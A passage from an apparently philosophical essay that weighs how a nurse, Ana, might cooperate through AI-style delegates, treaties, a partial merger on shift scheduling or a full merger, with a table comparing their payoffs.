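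Ana could also merge on some matters only, for instance by letting a joint agent arrange nurses' shifts but not make decisions about their careers. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that unequal power is less objectionable when it is temporary, confined to certain contexts or easy to escape. A limited merger would confine the joint agent's power, and an expiry date would make it temporary. But the limit could be hard to enforce, because a joint agent that controlled only shifts could still push Ana out of her job by making her work every weekend.

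Finally, separate delegates could sign treaties. Ana's delegate might agree with the others to swap shifts for a year and leave everything else open. Ana would then give up only the decisions the treaty covered, but the delegates would face the difficulties of trading that Dai expected a merger to avoid.

To compare these terms, suppose that Ana's best plan would reach 74 with treaties and 76 with a merger on shifts alone, and that she would lose a third of *h* by giving up control of her shifts. She has five plans to choose from under every arrangement, so 4*a* + *d* doesn't change.

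| Arrangement | Worth to Ana, besides 4*a* + *d* | Best for her if |
|---|---|---|
| Separate delegates, no treaties | 70 + *h* | never |
| Separate delegates with treaties | 74 + *h* | *h* is more than 6 |
| Merger on shifts only | 76 + ⅔*h* | *h* is between 3 and 6 |
| Full merger with five plans | 78 | *h* is less than 3 |

When Ana's only alternative to a full merger was her own delegate without treaties, she should have refused the merger only if *h* was more than 8. With these other terms available, she should refuse it if *h* is more than 3, but no value of *h* makes it best for her to refuse every form of cooperation. These numbers would change if treaties took a lot of resources to enforce, or if the other nurses had already merged and refused to deal with anyone outside.
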